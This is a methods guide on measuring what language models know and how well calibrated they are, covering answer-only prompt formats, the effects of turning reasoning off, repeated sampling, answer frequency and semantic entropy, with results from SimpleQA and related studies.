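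A JSON schema describes the structure that a reply must have. JSON is a standard text format for data, and many services can force a model's output to fit a schema. A minimal one for this task is:

`{"type": "object", "properties": {"answer": {"type": "string"}}, "required": ["answer"], "additionalProperties": false}`

The reply would then be `{"answer": "Michio Sugeno"}`, which a program can read without guessing where the answer starts. But the schema controls only the structure, so the model could still put a whole paragraph inside the quotation marks, and it may reason before it writes any JSON. A schema that requires an answer may also discourage refusals, so the tester should tell the model what to write if it doesn't know.

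A length limit cuts the reply off after a set number of tokens. For a short answer, the tester might use:

`max_tokens: 20`

A token limit doesn't make the model more concise. If the model starts with "The recipient of the 2010 award was", the limit may cut off the name. On Claude models, reasoning tokens also count towards the limit, so a reply can end before any visible text appears. The same limit also allows different amounts of text on different models. Haiku 5.5 splits the same text into about 30% more tokens than Haiku 4.5.

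Truncation can even give a reply false credit. If the limit cuts "Michio Sugeno" to "Michio", Tran's containment rule marks the reply correct because the answer key includes that word.

### What each family accepts

All the models in the table accept a system or developer message and a limit on output length. They differ in the other three formats.

| Models | Reasoning off | Prefill | JSON schema |
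|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5 | No | No | Yes, with an exception for Fable |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Yes, up to high effort | No | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Yes, by default | Yes, with thinking off | Yes |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | No | No, going by 2025 models | Yes |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Yes | No, going by 2025 models | Yes |
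| Gemini 3 Pro | No | Yes, through OpenRouter | Yes |
| Qwen3, run by the tester | Yes, on models with both modes | Yes | Yes, with suitable software |
| Llama 3, run by the tester | No reasoning mode | Yes | Yes, with suitable software |

Organisations that manage their own encryption keys cannot use schemas with Fable 5.2. GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 may differ from the earlier models in their families.

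A plain instruction is the only format that works with every model family. The strictest combination, turning reasoning off and prefilling the start of the response, is available for Llama, Qwen and some older Claude models, but not for the strongest models from Anthropic or OpenAI.

### Two attempts to prevent reasoning

In September 2026, Subramani tested how well GPT-6 Astra and the older GPT-5.6 Sol could answer without reasoning. The questions chained several facts together. For one of them, the model had to recall which inventor Belgrade's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname, and name the chemical element with that atomic number.

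Astra has no `none` setting, so the test relied on the prompt to prevent reasoning. A developer message told the model not to reason or write any steps, and included the line "Emit the final answer on your very first token." The user's message ended by asking for exactly one word. Subramani ran 24 prompts at least 20 times each, for 540 replies per model, and OpenAI's interface reported zero reasoning tokens every time.

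That is good evidence that the instruction worked, if OpenAI's count is accurate. Subramani also noted that the replies contained no visible working and that Astra sometimes got the hardest questions wrong. A person who knew the facts could have worked out the answers to those questions in about two minutes, so a model using hidden reasoning would probably have done better. Subramani suspected that it would be hard to get Claude models to answer without any reasoning, which fits Anthropic's results with Fable 5.2.

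Greenblatt had more trouble with Gemini 3 Pro in a January 2026 test of similar chained questions. He could not switch off Gemini's reasoning, so he sent a prefill through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models. He also included 20 worked examples because they greatly reduced how often Gemini reasoned. If a reply still contained reasoning, he marked it wrong.

Greenblatt limited replies to 20 tokens, which would leave little room for useful reasoning. Raising the limit did not change the results much. Gemini might still have produced reasoning that OpenRouter failed to pass on. Greenblatt put the chance that this had seriously inflated Gemini's scores at a little under 10%.

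Marking these replies wrong prevents a model from gaining by breaking the rule, but the score then depends on both whether the model knows the answer and whether it follows the format. An earlier result of Greenblatt's may show this effect. He added a run of counting numbers to prompts containing generated arithmetic problems, to give models more text to process before they answered. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 43.2% to 56.8%, but Gemini 3 Pro's fell from 53.2% to 31.8%. He later found that some prompts of this kind made Gemini models reason much more often, so Gemini 3 Pro's score may have fallen because more of its replies were disqualified, not because its arithmetic got worse.

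The alternative is to ask again until the model replies without reasoning. Greenblatt did this for one question on which Gemini always reasoned at a temperature of 0. At 0.3 he collected eight replies without reasoning, and all eight were right. Asking again separates whether the model can recall the answer from whether it follows the instruction not to reason. But it can select for easy cases, since a model may be more likely to skip reasoning when it can recall the answer.

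### Checking the replies

A tester should record several things for every reply before grading it.

The number of reasoning tokens shows whether the model reasoned. The tester cannot judge this from the text on current Claude models, because Anthropic omits the thinking text by default and the reply contains an empty thinking block. A program that looks only for thinking text would wrongly conclude that the model answered without reasoning, so the tester should look for the block itself.

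The **parse rate** is the share of replies from which a program can extract an answer. The tester has to decide in advance what the program may ignore. Greenblatt's program removed a few fixed openings, such as "the answer is", and treated any other introduction as a failure. Switching reasoning off can lower the parse rate. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 occasionally includes internal formatting tags in its reply when reasoning is off.

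**Refusals** can be abstentions, where the model writes that it doesn't know, or blocks by a safety filter, which give no evidence about the model's knowledge. Claude's interface marks blocked requests with a stop reason of "refusal" and can name a category, such as biological or cyber harm. A harmless question about a virus could trigger the filter. On Haiku 5.5, a prompt that asks the model to write out its reasoning could also trigger it, which matters when comparing bare answers with explained ones. Anthropic also offers an option that sends some blocked requests to another model. A tester should leave it off to keep that model's answers out of the results.

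**Truncated answers** have a stop reason showing that the reply reached the length limit. The tester should raise the limit and ask again, because the missing words might have contained the answer.

It also helps to check that the service applied the settings. Anthropic's interface returns an error if a request to Sonnet 5.5 includes a temperature, but OpenRouter's *Claude 5 Sonnet Migration Guide* states that OpenRouter ignores the setting for Sonnet 5. A tester could therefore run the same questions through OpenRouter at five temperatures, get no error, and end up with five runs that used identical settings.

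These checks can affect whether one model looks better than another. Suppose a tester asks each of two models 1,000 questions. Model A gives a usable bare answer to 980 and Model B to 800, and both are right on 60% of their usable answers. If the tester counts the other replies as wrong, A scores 58.8% and B scores 48%, but if the tester leaves them out, both score 60%.

Neither figure shows which model knows more. B's accuracy would be 48% if all 200 of its missing answers were wrong and 68% if they were all right. The same calculation for A gives a range of 58.8% to 60.8%, which lies entirely within B's. To compare what the models know, the tester first needs to get B to comply more often.

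### When a model recognises words it did not write

Prefills and worked examples present the tester's words as the model's own. Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, tested whether models notice this. They asked models about harmless preferences, such as indie or blockbuster games, and kept the questions where a model chose the same option in all seven rewordings. They then inserted text arguing for the other option and let the model continue.

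Afterwards they asked the model whether any of the earlier text had come from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 correctly said so in 9% to 35% of cases, depending on where they had inserted the text, and it never attributed its own text to someone else. With the most helpful prompt they tried, it recognised 95% of the insertions in its reasoning.

When the inserted text was a complete earlier reply, Opus 4.5 also went back to its own preference without reporting anything odd in 28% of cases, and flagged the text but went along with it in 4%. When the inserted text was the opening of the current reply, these rates were 12% and 28%.

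These insertions argued for a position, and the openings were about 25 words long. A neutral "Answer:" takes no position, so it probably affects a factual test less. Worked examples are more like the insertions because they are invented earlier replies. If one contains a mistake, the model may treat the conversation as strange or start copying the mistake, and either could change its later answers.

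Small formatting errors can make the problem worse. In another part of the study, the testing software had put hidden tags into GPT-5.2's messages. Opus 4.5 mentioned the tags as a clue to who had written the messages, and removing the tags changed its judgements substantially. Wang and colleagues found that a mismatch in style mainly affects whether a model flags the text, while a mismatch in preference mainly affects whether it changes course. For a factual test, this means using correct examples written in the model's usual style and inspecting the exact request the software sends.

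### One prompt for every family, or one for each?

Suppose a tester tries two answer-only prompts on two models and gets these invented accuracies:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | 58% |
| Model B | 55% | 60% |

A leads by seven points with Prompt 1, but B leads by two with Prompt 2. If each model gets its best prompt, A leads by two. A study that reported only one of these comparisons could favor either model, depending on which one it reported.

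The argument for giving every model the same prompt is that only the model changes. Other researchers can repeat the test easily, and nobody can favour one model by working harder on its prompt. Using the same prompt also matches what a company would do if it replaced one model with another and kept its existing instructions.

Models given the same prompt may still run under different conditions. Each family wraps the prompt in its own chat template, and the default amount of reasoning varies. Fable 5.2 runs at high effort by default, and Opus 5.5 at medium. The prompt's writer probably developed it on one model, which may give that model's family an advantage.

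The argument for tuning the prompt to each family is that a test of knowledge shouldn't penalise a model for misunderstanding the format. Sometimes tuning is unavoidable, because one family rejects a setting that another needs. But if Gemini with a prefill and 20 examples beats a GPT model with a developer message, the tester cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the model and how much from the prompt.

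Tuning can also raise a model's measured accuracy by luck. Suppose a tester tries ten prompts on 100 questions each, and every prompt has a true accuracy of 60%. If their errors were independent, the best of the ten would score about 67% on average. In practice the gain would be smaller, because prompts tested on the same questions tend to fail on the same ones. It would still favour whichever model was tested with more prompts, so the tester should choose prompts on one set of questions and measure accuracy on another.

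A reasonable compromise is to keep the question, the basic instruction and the grading rule the same, and change only what is necessary to get a bare answer. The tester would choose each family's settings by parse rate and reasoning tokens, without looking at accuracy, and allow every family the same number of attempts. Greenblatt's maths tests came close to this. They used the same wording for every model and put "Answer:" wherever the interface allowed it. Running every workable prompt on every model is better, because a table like the one above then shows whether the ranking depends on the prompt. This takes more runs, and formats that a family doesn't support will leave gaps in the table.

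The dilemma is less serious when the aim is to compare ways of estimating reliability. A tester can compare answer frequency with stated confidence on one model, using the same questions and settings for both methods, and then repeat the comparison on models from other families. Claude and Gemini then don't have to respond to a prompt in the same way. The prompt might still favour one method, particularly if asking for a confidence figure changes the answer.

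## Does forbidding reasoning or explanation change what a model gets right?

It often does, even on simple questions. Models get more questions like the Rosenblatt one right when they reason first, although these questions need no calculation or chain of deductions. A test that forbids reasoning can therefore miss facts the model has learned.

### Reasoning on and off

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off. They used the 1,000 questions in SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions, which is built from fixed templates. They sampled up to 100 answers per question in each mode.

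Their measure was pass@k, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts is right. If *c* of *n* sampled answers are right, the estimate is:

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - \binom{n-c}{k}\bigg/\binom{n}{k}$$

Suppose a model names Sugeno in three of 100 attempts. Its pass@1 is 3%, its pass@10 is 27% and its pass@100 is 100%.

Reasoning raised pass@k for all three models on both question sets. The gain was often larger with many attempts than with one, and in some cases pass@k nearly doubled. Pass@100 measures whether a model can produce the right answer at all. A model with a high pass@100 can still be unreliable, because a user normally gets one answer, and 100 varied guesses at a year will often include the right one.

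The gains don't seem to come from breaking hard questions into steps. About 90% of the questions in SimpleQA Verified ask for a single fact. The more complex ones didn't benefit noticeably more, although there were too few for a firm comparison.

### Why reasoning helps with simple facts

Part of the benefit of reasoning comes from extra computation, because every token a model writes before its answer gives it another round of processing. Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to match the reasoning's length. Accuracy on one attempt rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions. Writing the sentence only once helped less than repeating it.

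In a later part of the study, the same model averaged 27.9% and 56.9% with its own reasoning. If those figures are comparable, meaningless filler accounts for most of the gain on a single attempt. But real reasoning still did better over many attempts, and very long filler made results worse.

The content of the reasoning also helps. Gekhman and colleagues extracted the facts the model mentioned while reasoning, removed any statement that gave away the answer, and put the rest into the prompt with reasoning off. This recovered most of the gain in pass@k from reasoning, while filler of similar length recovered less. For example, Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning wrongly named Jitari Malla as the 10th king of Nepal. When it reasoned, it listed the kings in order and answered Birendra, which is correct. It also answered Birendra with reasoning off when the prompt contained the list without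 the tenth name.

The facts a model recalls along the way can be false. Gekhman and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Flash check each one separately, this time with access to web search:

| Facts in the reasoning | Right answers, SimpleQA Verified | Right answers, EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| All correct | 41.4% | 71.1% |
| At least one false | 26.4% | 32.2% |

Hard questions could cause both false facts and wrong answers, so they also compared different attempts at the same question. For each question, they plotted the success rate of attempts with false facts against the rate of attempts with only correct facts. The fitted lines had slopes of 0.84 and 0.86, where 1 would mean no difference. Some of those rates come from as few as ten attempts, and random error in them also pulls a slope below 1. The link between false facts and wrong answers is therefore probably weaker than the table suggests.

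### Stored facts and recalled facts

A wrong answer can mean that the model never learned the fact, or that it learned the fact but failed to retrieve it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate these cases. They tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia, using answer-only prompts and sampling eight answers to each question at a temperature of 1. A model passed a question if more than half of its gradable answers were right.

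In this study, a fact counts as *encoded* if the model can reproduce it when given the article's text up to the point where the fact appears. The model either continues the text or answers a question about it, and passing either task is enough. Reasoning is always off.

A model *knows* a fact if it passes all four ordinary questions about it. Two are direct, such as where Oasis played their first gig, and two are reversed, such as which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club. *Direct recall* means the model has encoded the fact and knows it without reasoning.

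GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 95–98% of the facts but failed to recall 26–34% of them directly. With reasoning on, they still failed on 11–12%. Across the models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that a model had encoded but could not recall directly, but only 5–20% of those it had not encoded.

Forbidding reasoning reduced recall of rare facts most. Gemini 3 Pro had encoded 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of pages and 99.5% from the most-viewed fifth. Of the encoded facts, it directly recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. Reasoning added 20.1 points for rare facts and 11.3 for popular ones. Nearly every model also did worse on reversed questions than on direct ones, but the models did equally well on both when they could pick the answer from a list.

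Some of the gap between encoding and recall comes from the definitions. If a model had an independent 90% chance of passing any question, it would pass at least one of two 99% of the time and all four only 66% of the time. The definitions can't explain the whole gap, because reasoning closed much of it under the same strict test. Gemini 3 Pro's true rate of direct recall may be lower than its results suggest, because Calderon and colleagues set its reasoning budget to zero, but Greenblatt could not fully switch its reasoning off. Facts in Wikipedia are fairly prominent, and models may have encoded far fewer facts from obscure sources.

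### Why longer reasoning can fail to help

Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, made 14 reasoning models reason for longer on 800 SimpleQA questions and on FRAMES, a set of 824 questions that often combine several facts. Accuracy didn't rise consistently for most models, which seems to contradict Google's conclusion. OpenAI's o4-mini used more than eight times as many reasoning tokens with almost no change in accuracy.

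Gekhman and colleagues compared no reasoning with some, while Zhao and colleagues mainly compared some reasoning with more. Zhao and colleagues also ran a smaller test with reasoning off, and those results are closer to Gekhman's. The table gives their SimpleQA figures, with the last two columns calculated from them.

| Model | Reasoning | Right | Wrong | Not attempted | Share of attempts that were right |
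|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Minimal | 20.1% | 24.5% | 55.4% | 45% |
| GPT-5 | Low | 41.4% | 14.9% | 43.7% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Off | 12.6% | 29.1% | 58.3% | 30% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | On | 22.4% | 48.1% | 29.5% | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Off | 23.0% | 37.5% | 39.5% | 38% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | On | 25.9% | 46.3% | 27.8% | 36% |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 3.8% | 77.1% | 19.1% | 5% |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 3.3% | 30.0% | 66.7% | 10% |

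GPT-5's accuracy doubled with an average of fewer than 500 reasoning tokens per question, and further reasoning brought little or no gain. Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, probably had few of these facts to retrieve. Reasoning mainly made it decline to answer more often, which removed many wrong answers but added no right ones.

Gemini 2.5 Flash got more questions right mostly because it attempted more of them, and its attempts were hardly more accurate than before. Much of the effect of longer reasoning also came from changes in willingness to answer. When the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b moved from low to high effort, its rate of wrong answers on SimpleQA rose by 25 percentage points, and 95% of the new errors were on questions it had declined at low effort. In one case, the model first guessed that a professor had received an award "maybe in 2005", then invented supporting details and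 answered 2005.

Zhao and colleagues also offer a mathematical argument. Let *A* be the right answer to question *q*, *M* the trained model, and *R* its final reply after any amount of reasoning. Then:

$$I(A; R \mid q) \le I(A; M \mid q)$$

Here *I* measures how much one thing reveals about another. Without outside sources, a reply can't contain more information about the right answer than the model does. But an immediate answer may not use all of it, and Zhao and colleagues accept that reasoning can help then. This fits Calderon and colleagues' finding that reasoning mostly recovers facts the model has already encoded.

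Reasoning can also raise a model's overall accuracy while some of its answers change from right to wrong. Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Factual Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models via Mixed-Mode Advantage Regularization*, ran Qwen3-32B on trivia questions with and without reasoning. With reasoning, 10.2% of the answers changed from wrong to right and 6.3% from right to wrong, a net gain of about four points. If they sampled the replies at random, some answers would have changed between two runs in the same mode, so reasoning may not have caused all of these changes.

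### Short answers and false premises

Forbidding explanation can have the same effect as forbidding reasoning if the explanation would have come before the answer. An explanation written after the answer can't change it. In *Thinking Inertia* (2026), an instruction to work step by step brought visible reasoning back even when the models' reasoning mode was off. Turning that mode off also suppressed visible reasoning less on open-ended questions than on yes/no ones. An ordinary chat reply may therefore include some reasoning that an answer-only prompt removes.

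Room to explain also lets a model object to the question. *Phare* (Le Jeune, Malézieux and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark from the AI testing company Giskard, tested 17 models with either neutral instructions or requests for brevity, such as answering "in a few words". Requests for brevity lowered resistance to misinformation by up to 20%. The effect was statistically significant for 11 of the models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B, but not for GPT-4o mini or Llama 3.3 70B.

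Le Jeune and colleagues built their questions from satirical articles, and many assumed something false. One example in their grading instructions asks for the name of the first canine president of the US, and a model passed if it rejected the premise instead of supplying a dog's name. Other questions were reasonable but had a satirical answer, such as yoga for the second most common cause of death in the US. On those, a model passed if it avoided the satirical answer, even if its own answer was wrong. The 20% figure therefore isn't a loss of accuracy on ordinary factual questions.

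Dora (2025), in *Good answers are not necessarily factual answers*, suggests that brevity harms accuracy because correcting a false premise takes more words than accepting it. If so, an answer-only prompt that allows a reply such as "false premise" could help, but the *Phare* experiment didn't test this. Reasoning may not solve the problem, since Berenstein (2025), in *Phare LLM benchmark V2*, reports that reasoning models were better at rejecting openly stated false claims but had no statistical advantage on leading questions or subtle false premises.

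The same request for brevity can also shorten some models' answers more than others'. In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (2026), one instruction shortened large models' answers by 60% and small models' by only 15%. Comparing models under that instruction would partly measure how much each one had to leave out.

### The same fact in a longer request

In *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš tested whether a model that gets a fact right when asked for it alone also gets it right in a longer answer. They wrote five questions on each of 600 topics, then asked 16 small models each topic's questions both separately and in one request.

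The two forms received the same correctness label for 73–78% of the facts. If a model were independently right 40% of the time in each form, the labels would still match 52% of the time. Much of the agreement came from facts the model got wrong in both forms, possibly with different wrong answers. When the labels differed, the short answer was usually the right one.

Grading errors probably make the mismatch look larger than it is. The model grader had an 8% error rate on short answers and disagreed with a human on 5.2% of long ones. If its errors on the two forms were independent, they alone would make the short and long labels differ for about 12% of facts, which is roughly half the observed mismatch.

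Accuracy in the long answers fell from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. The next fact was correct 57% of the time after four correct facts in a row, but only 24% of the time after three errors in a row. Ul Islam and colleagues interpret this as momentum within the reply. However, half of their topics came from Wikipedia's most-viewed pages and half from its least-viewed, so a run of right answers may just mean that the model knows the topic well.

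### What an answer-only estimate can stand for

With reasoning off, an answer-only estimate measures how likely a model is to answer a standalone question correctly right away. This is the right measure for a service that uses the model that way, such as a program that fills in one database field at a time. It does not measure everything the model has learned. The estimate will usually be too low for a model that reasons before answering, especially on rare facts, and may be too high for facts in the middle of a long reply. If all the test questions have true premises, the estimate does not show how the model handles false ones.

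Forbidding reasoning can also change how models rank. In Zhao and colleagues' results, Claude Sonnet 4 leads GPT-5 by 23.0% to 20.1% without reasoning, but GPT-5 leads by 41.4% to 25.9% with it. The prompts also differed, since only GPT-5 was instructed to answer just when sure, but a buyer who planned to use reasoning would have learned little from the comparison without it.

The estimate also applies only to a particular answer. If 14 of 20 bare replies name Sugeno, but the model names someone else after reasoning, the 70% doesn't apply to the new name. When the answers match, a tester can use graded questions to convert the bare score into one for ordinary use. For example, if answers with a bare frequency of 70% are right 85% of the time when the model also gives them after reasoning, 85% is the figure to show users. Most of the results above come from models released in 2025 or earlier,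 and the gap between bare and reasoned answers may differ in current models.

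## What does asking the same question many times reveal?

Repeating a question shows how strongly a model favours one answer over the others. The attempts have to be independent, so the tester starts a new conversation each time and keeps the prompt and settings the same. The procedure has four steps:

1. Ask the question *n* times at a stated temperature.
2. Put the replies that mean the same thing into one group.
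3. Take the largest group's answer as the model's answer. The group's share of the replies is the answer frequency, which serves as the confidence in that answer.
4. On test questions, grade that answer against the key, then compare frequency with accuracy over many questions.

In the Rosenblatt example, 14 of the 20 replies name Michio Sugeno, four name the same other person and two decline. The answer frequency is 14/20, or 0.70.

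Frequency ignores how the other six replies are spread. Entropy takes them into account. If *p<sub>g</sub>* is the share of replies in group *g*, the entropy is:

$$H = -\sum_g p_g \ln p_g$$

The entropy is 0 when every reply means the same and rises as the replies spread over more groups. It is measured in nats because the formula uses natural logarithms. For shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the entropy is about 0.80 nats. If the six other replies had all named the same person, it would be 0.61, and if they had named six different people, it would be 1.15. The most common answer has a frequency of 0.70 in all three cases.

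*How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) includes two simpler scores, the number of groups (three here) and one minus the largest group's share (0.30 here). The second contains the same information as answer frequency, but it rises as answer frequency falls.

These figures treat the two refusals as a separate group. Leaving them out raises the frequency to 0.78 and lowers the entropy to 0.53. If refusals are the largest group, the tester has no answer to grade and has to either record an abstention or use the most frequent real answer.

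### Deciding which replies mean the same

Exact text matching would put "Sugeno" and "Michio Sugeno" in different groups. If nine of the 14 correct replies used the full name and five used the surname, the frequency would drop from 0.70 to 0.45, even though the model was just as consistent.

Semantic entropy, which Lorenz Kuhn, Yarin Gal and Sebastian Farquhar introduced in 2023, groups replies by meaning before calculating the entropy. Two replies go in the same group only if each entails the other, meaning that whenever one is true, the other must be too. "October 23, 2018" entails "October 2018", but not the other way round, so they go in separate groups. A small language model trained to recognise entailment usually makes these comparisons. The tester can give it the question along with each reply, since a name alone isn't a statement that could be true or false.

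*The Confidence Manifold* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which samples five replies at a temperature of 0.7 and groups them with an entailment model called DeBERTa. The tester can also ask a general-purpose model which replies give the same answer. Either kind of model can group replies incorrectly. Splitting one answer into two groups makes the tested model look less certain than it is, and merging answers that name different people with the same surname makes it look more certain.

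### How far off can 20 attempts be?

Another 20 attempts at the Rosenblatt question might produce 12 or 16 replies naming Sugeno. The usual measure of this variation is the standard error:

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{f(1-f)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.7 \times 0.3}{20}} \approx 0.10$$

A 95% confidence interval for the model's true chance of naming Sugeno runs from about 48% to 85%, so twenty attempts can show that Sugeno is a common answer but can't distinguish a 60% chance from an 80% one.

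If all 20 replies agree, the formula gives a standard error of zero, which is misleading. Suppose the model has a chance *d* of giving some other answer on each attempt. It will then give 20 matching answers with probability (1 − *d*)<sup>20</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives the largest disagreement rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

$$d = 1 - 0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.14$$

A model that has given the same answer 20 times out of 20 might still give a different one about 14% of the time.

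The largest group's share also tends to be too high, because the tester picks the group after seeing which is largest. If a model gives two answers with equal probability, the larger group in 20 replies contains 59% of them on average, not 50%. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, avoid this by choosing the answer from half of the replies and measuring its frequency in the other half. This estimate can be slightly too low, because the answer chosen from the first half is sometimes not the model's most probable answer.

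Entropy has the opposite bias, because small samples often miss rare answers and so make the replies look less varied than they should. An answer with a 5% chance of appearing on each attempt has a 36% chance of never appearing in 20 attempts. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed that the usual count-based estimate of semantic entropy is too low. They corrected it by estimating how many different meanings the model could produce, including those that had not appeared in the sample. The estimated number of meanings alone flagged wrong answers as well as or better than many methods that were more complicated.

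### The SimpleQA experiment

The SimpleQA study tested how often a model gives the same answer when asked a factual question repeatedly. Wei and colleagues had human trainers write questions that each had a single answer, which would not change over time and was available by the end of 2023. Each trainer supplied a web page supporting the answer. A second trainer then answered the question without seeing the first answer, and Wei and colleagues kept the question only if the two answers matched and the trainers' sources came from at least two websites.

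The questions also had to be difficult for OpenAI's own models. The trainers saw four replies to each question, mostly from versions of GPT-4, and had to write a new question if none of the replies was wrong. About a third of the answers in the final set are dates, a quarter are people and 15% are numbers.

The model grader was instructed to check numbers to the precision of the answer key, so for a key of "120k" it should accept 115k and 124k but reject 113k. GPT-4o got 38.2% of the questions right and declined 1.0%, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right and declined 35.0%. OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, did best, with 42.7% right.

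Wei and colleagues then tested calibration in two ways. In both tests, they used the same prompt to ask the model for its best guess and a confidence score from 0% to 100%, so neither test used an answer-only prompt.

The first plot compared stated confidence with accuracy in 15 bins of equal width. Accuracy rose with confidence but was well below the stated figure, so the models were consistently overconfident.

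For the second plot, they asked each question 100 times at a temperature of 1. They grouped identical answers, kept the most frequent one for each question, and sorted these by frequency into 30 equal-sized bins. Accuracy rose with frequency for every model. For o1-preview, accuracy roughly equaled frequency, so answers it gave 70% of the time were right about 70% of the time. In both plots, o1-preview was better calibrated than the smaller o1-mini, and GPT-4o than GPT-4o mini.

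Two features of the design affect how far the frequency result applies elsewhere. Matching exact text splits some answers into several groups, which lowers their frequency and can hide overconfidence. The trainers also excluded questions that OpenAI's models always got right, so high-frequency answers were probably wrong more often than they would be on ordinary trivia, which can exaggerate overconfidence.

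### The same test on models from 2026

Wang, Xiao and colleagues ran a similar test on early-2026 models from five companies. They collected 50 replies to each SimpleQA question and used GPT-5.4 to group them by meaning. The table gives the accuracy of each model's most frequent answer and the ECE of three kinds of confidence.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE, answer frequency | ECE, frequency in the other half | ECE, stated confidence |
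|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.181 | 0.172 | 0.377 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.353 | 0.345 | 0.203 |
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.198 | 0.179 | 0.515 |
| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.522 | 0.512 | 0.602 |
| Grok 4.20, without reasoning | 22.9% | 0.365 | 0.349 | 0.606 |

None of these models matched o1-preview's result from 2024. Even for the best of them, frequency and accuracy differed by 18 percentage points on average. Part of the difference may come from the method, because grouping by meaning gives higher frequencies than matching exact text.

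Frequency was still better calibrated than stated confidence for four of the five models. The comparison is slightly biased against stated confidence, since Wang and colleagues recorded 100% whenever they could not find a figure in the reply. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026), which reused SimpleQA's confidence prompt, also found high stated confidence in wrong answers across model families.

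Splitting the replies into halves reduced ECE for every model, but only by 0.007 to 0.020. Some of that improvement occurs simply because the split slightly lowers the confidence figures. Lowering overconfident figures reduces ECE even if the new figures are worse estimates of the model's true answer frequencies.

The same models did much worse on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions. Their accuracy was between 5% and 21%, and the ECE of answer frequency was between 0.46 and 0.69. On PopQA, which asks about obscure people and things, the ECE was between 0.27 and 0.48.

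### When a model repeats the same wrong answer

Claude Opus 4.6 gave its favourite answer to a SimpleQA question 83.5% of the time on average, but that answer was right for only 48.2% of the questions. Even if Claude had been perfectly consistent on every question it got right, its wrong answers would have had an average frequency of at least 68%:

$$\frac{0.835 - 0.482}{1 - 0.482} \approx 0.68$$

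Refusals might explain part of this. The study marks every group of replies as right or wrong, so if "I don't know" replies formed a group, a question that Claude always declined would count as a wrong answer given 100% of the time. Earlier Claude models declined many SimpleQA questions.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, measured repeated errors more directly. They took a model's answer at a temperature of 0 and sampled 15 more at 0.5. If the first answer was wrong and all 15 others meant the same thing, they called it a self-consistent error. They tested nine Qwen and Llama models of different sizes on trivia and science questions. Larger models made far fewer errors that varied between attempts, but about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more. As models improve, repeated sampling may therefore miss a growing share of their remaining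 errors.

Tan and colleagues also tested whether semantic entropy could separate each kind of error from right answers. On trivia questions, the AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.92 for errors that varied, and between 0.44 and 0.52 for self-consistent ones, where 0.5 is chance. The low figures follow almost directly from the definition of semantic entropy, which is zero when every reply agrees, so a self-consistent error looks at least as reliable as any right answer.

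Common misconceptions are a likely source of such errors. *The Confidence Manifold* tested semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions built around misconceptions. Entropy averaged 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, and the AUROC was only 0.58.

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) gives the most detailed recent count. It analysed 265,000 replies that 53 people on a graduate course had collected from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, asking each question 50 times at a temperature of 1. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice science questions, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of the results, and 48% of those answers were wrong. These consistent errors made up about 37% of all its results and roughly seven in ten of its mistakes.

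Those figures are probably higher than they would be for questions like the Rosenblatt one. A model guessing among four options will often repeat a guess, and Ding found that part of the agreement came from the position of the options. A model that has to supply a name can give many more different answers. But models also repeat errors on tests where they do very well. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026), GPT-5 answered 1,037 questions from US law school admission tests five times each. When it got a question wrong, it typically chose the same wrong option all five times. Taking the most frequent answer raised its accuracy only from 97.3% to 99.0%.

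### Why equal frequencies can mean different accuracy

If two models each give their most common answer 70% of the time, one may still be right far more often than the other, because how often a model repeats an answer also depends on the sampling temperature and on how the developer trained the model.

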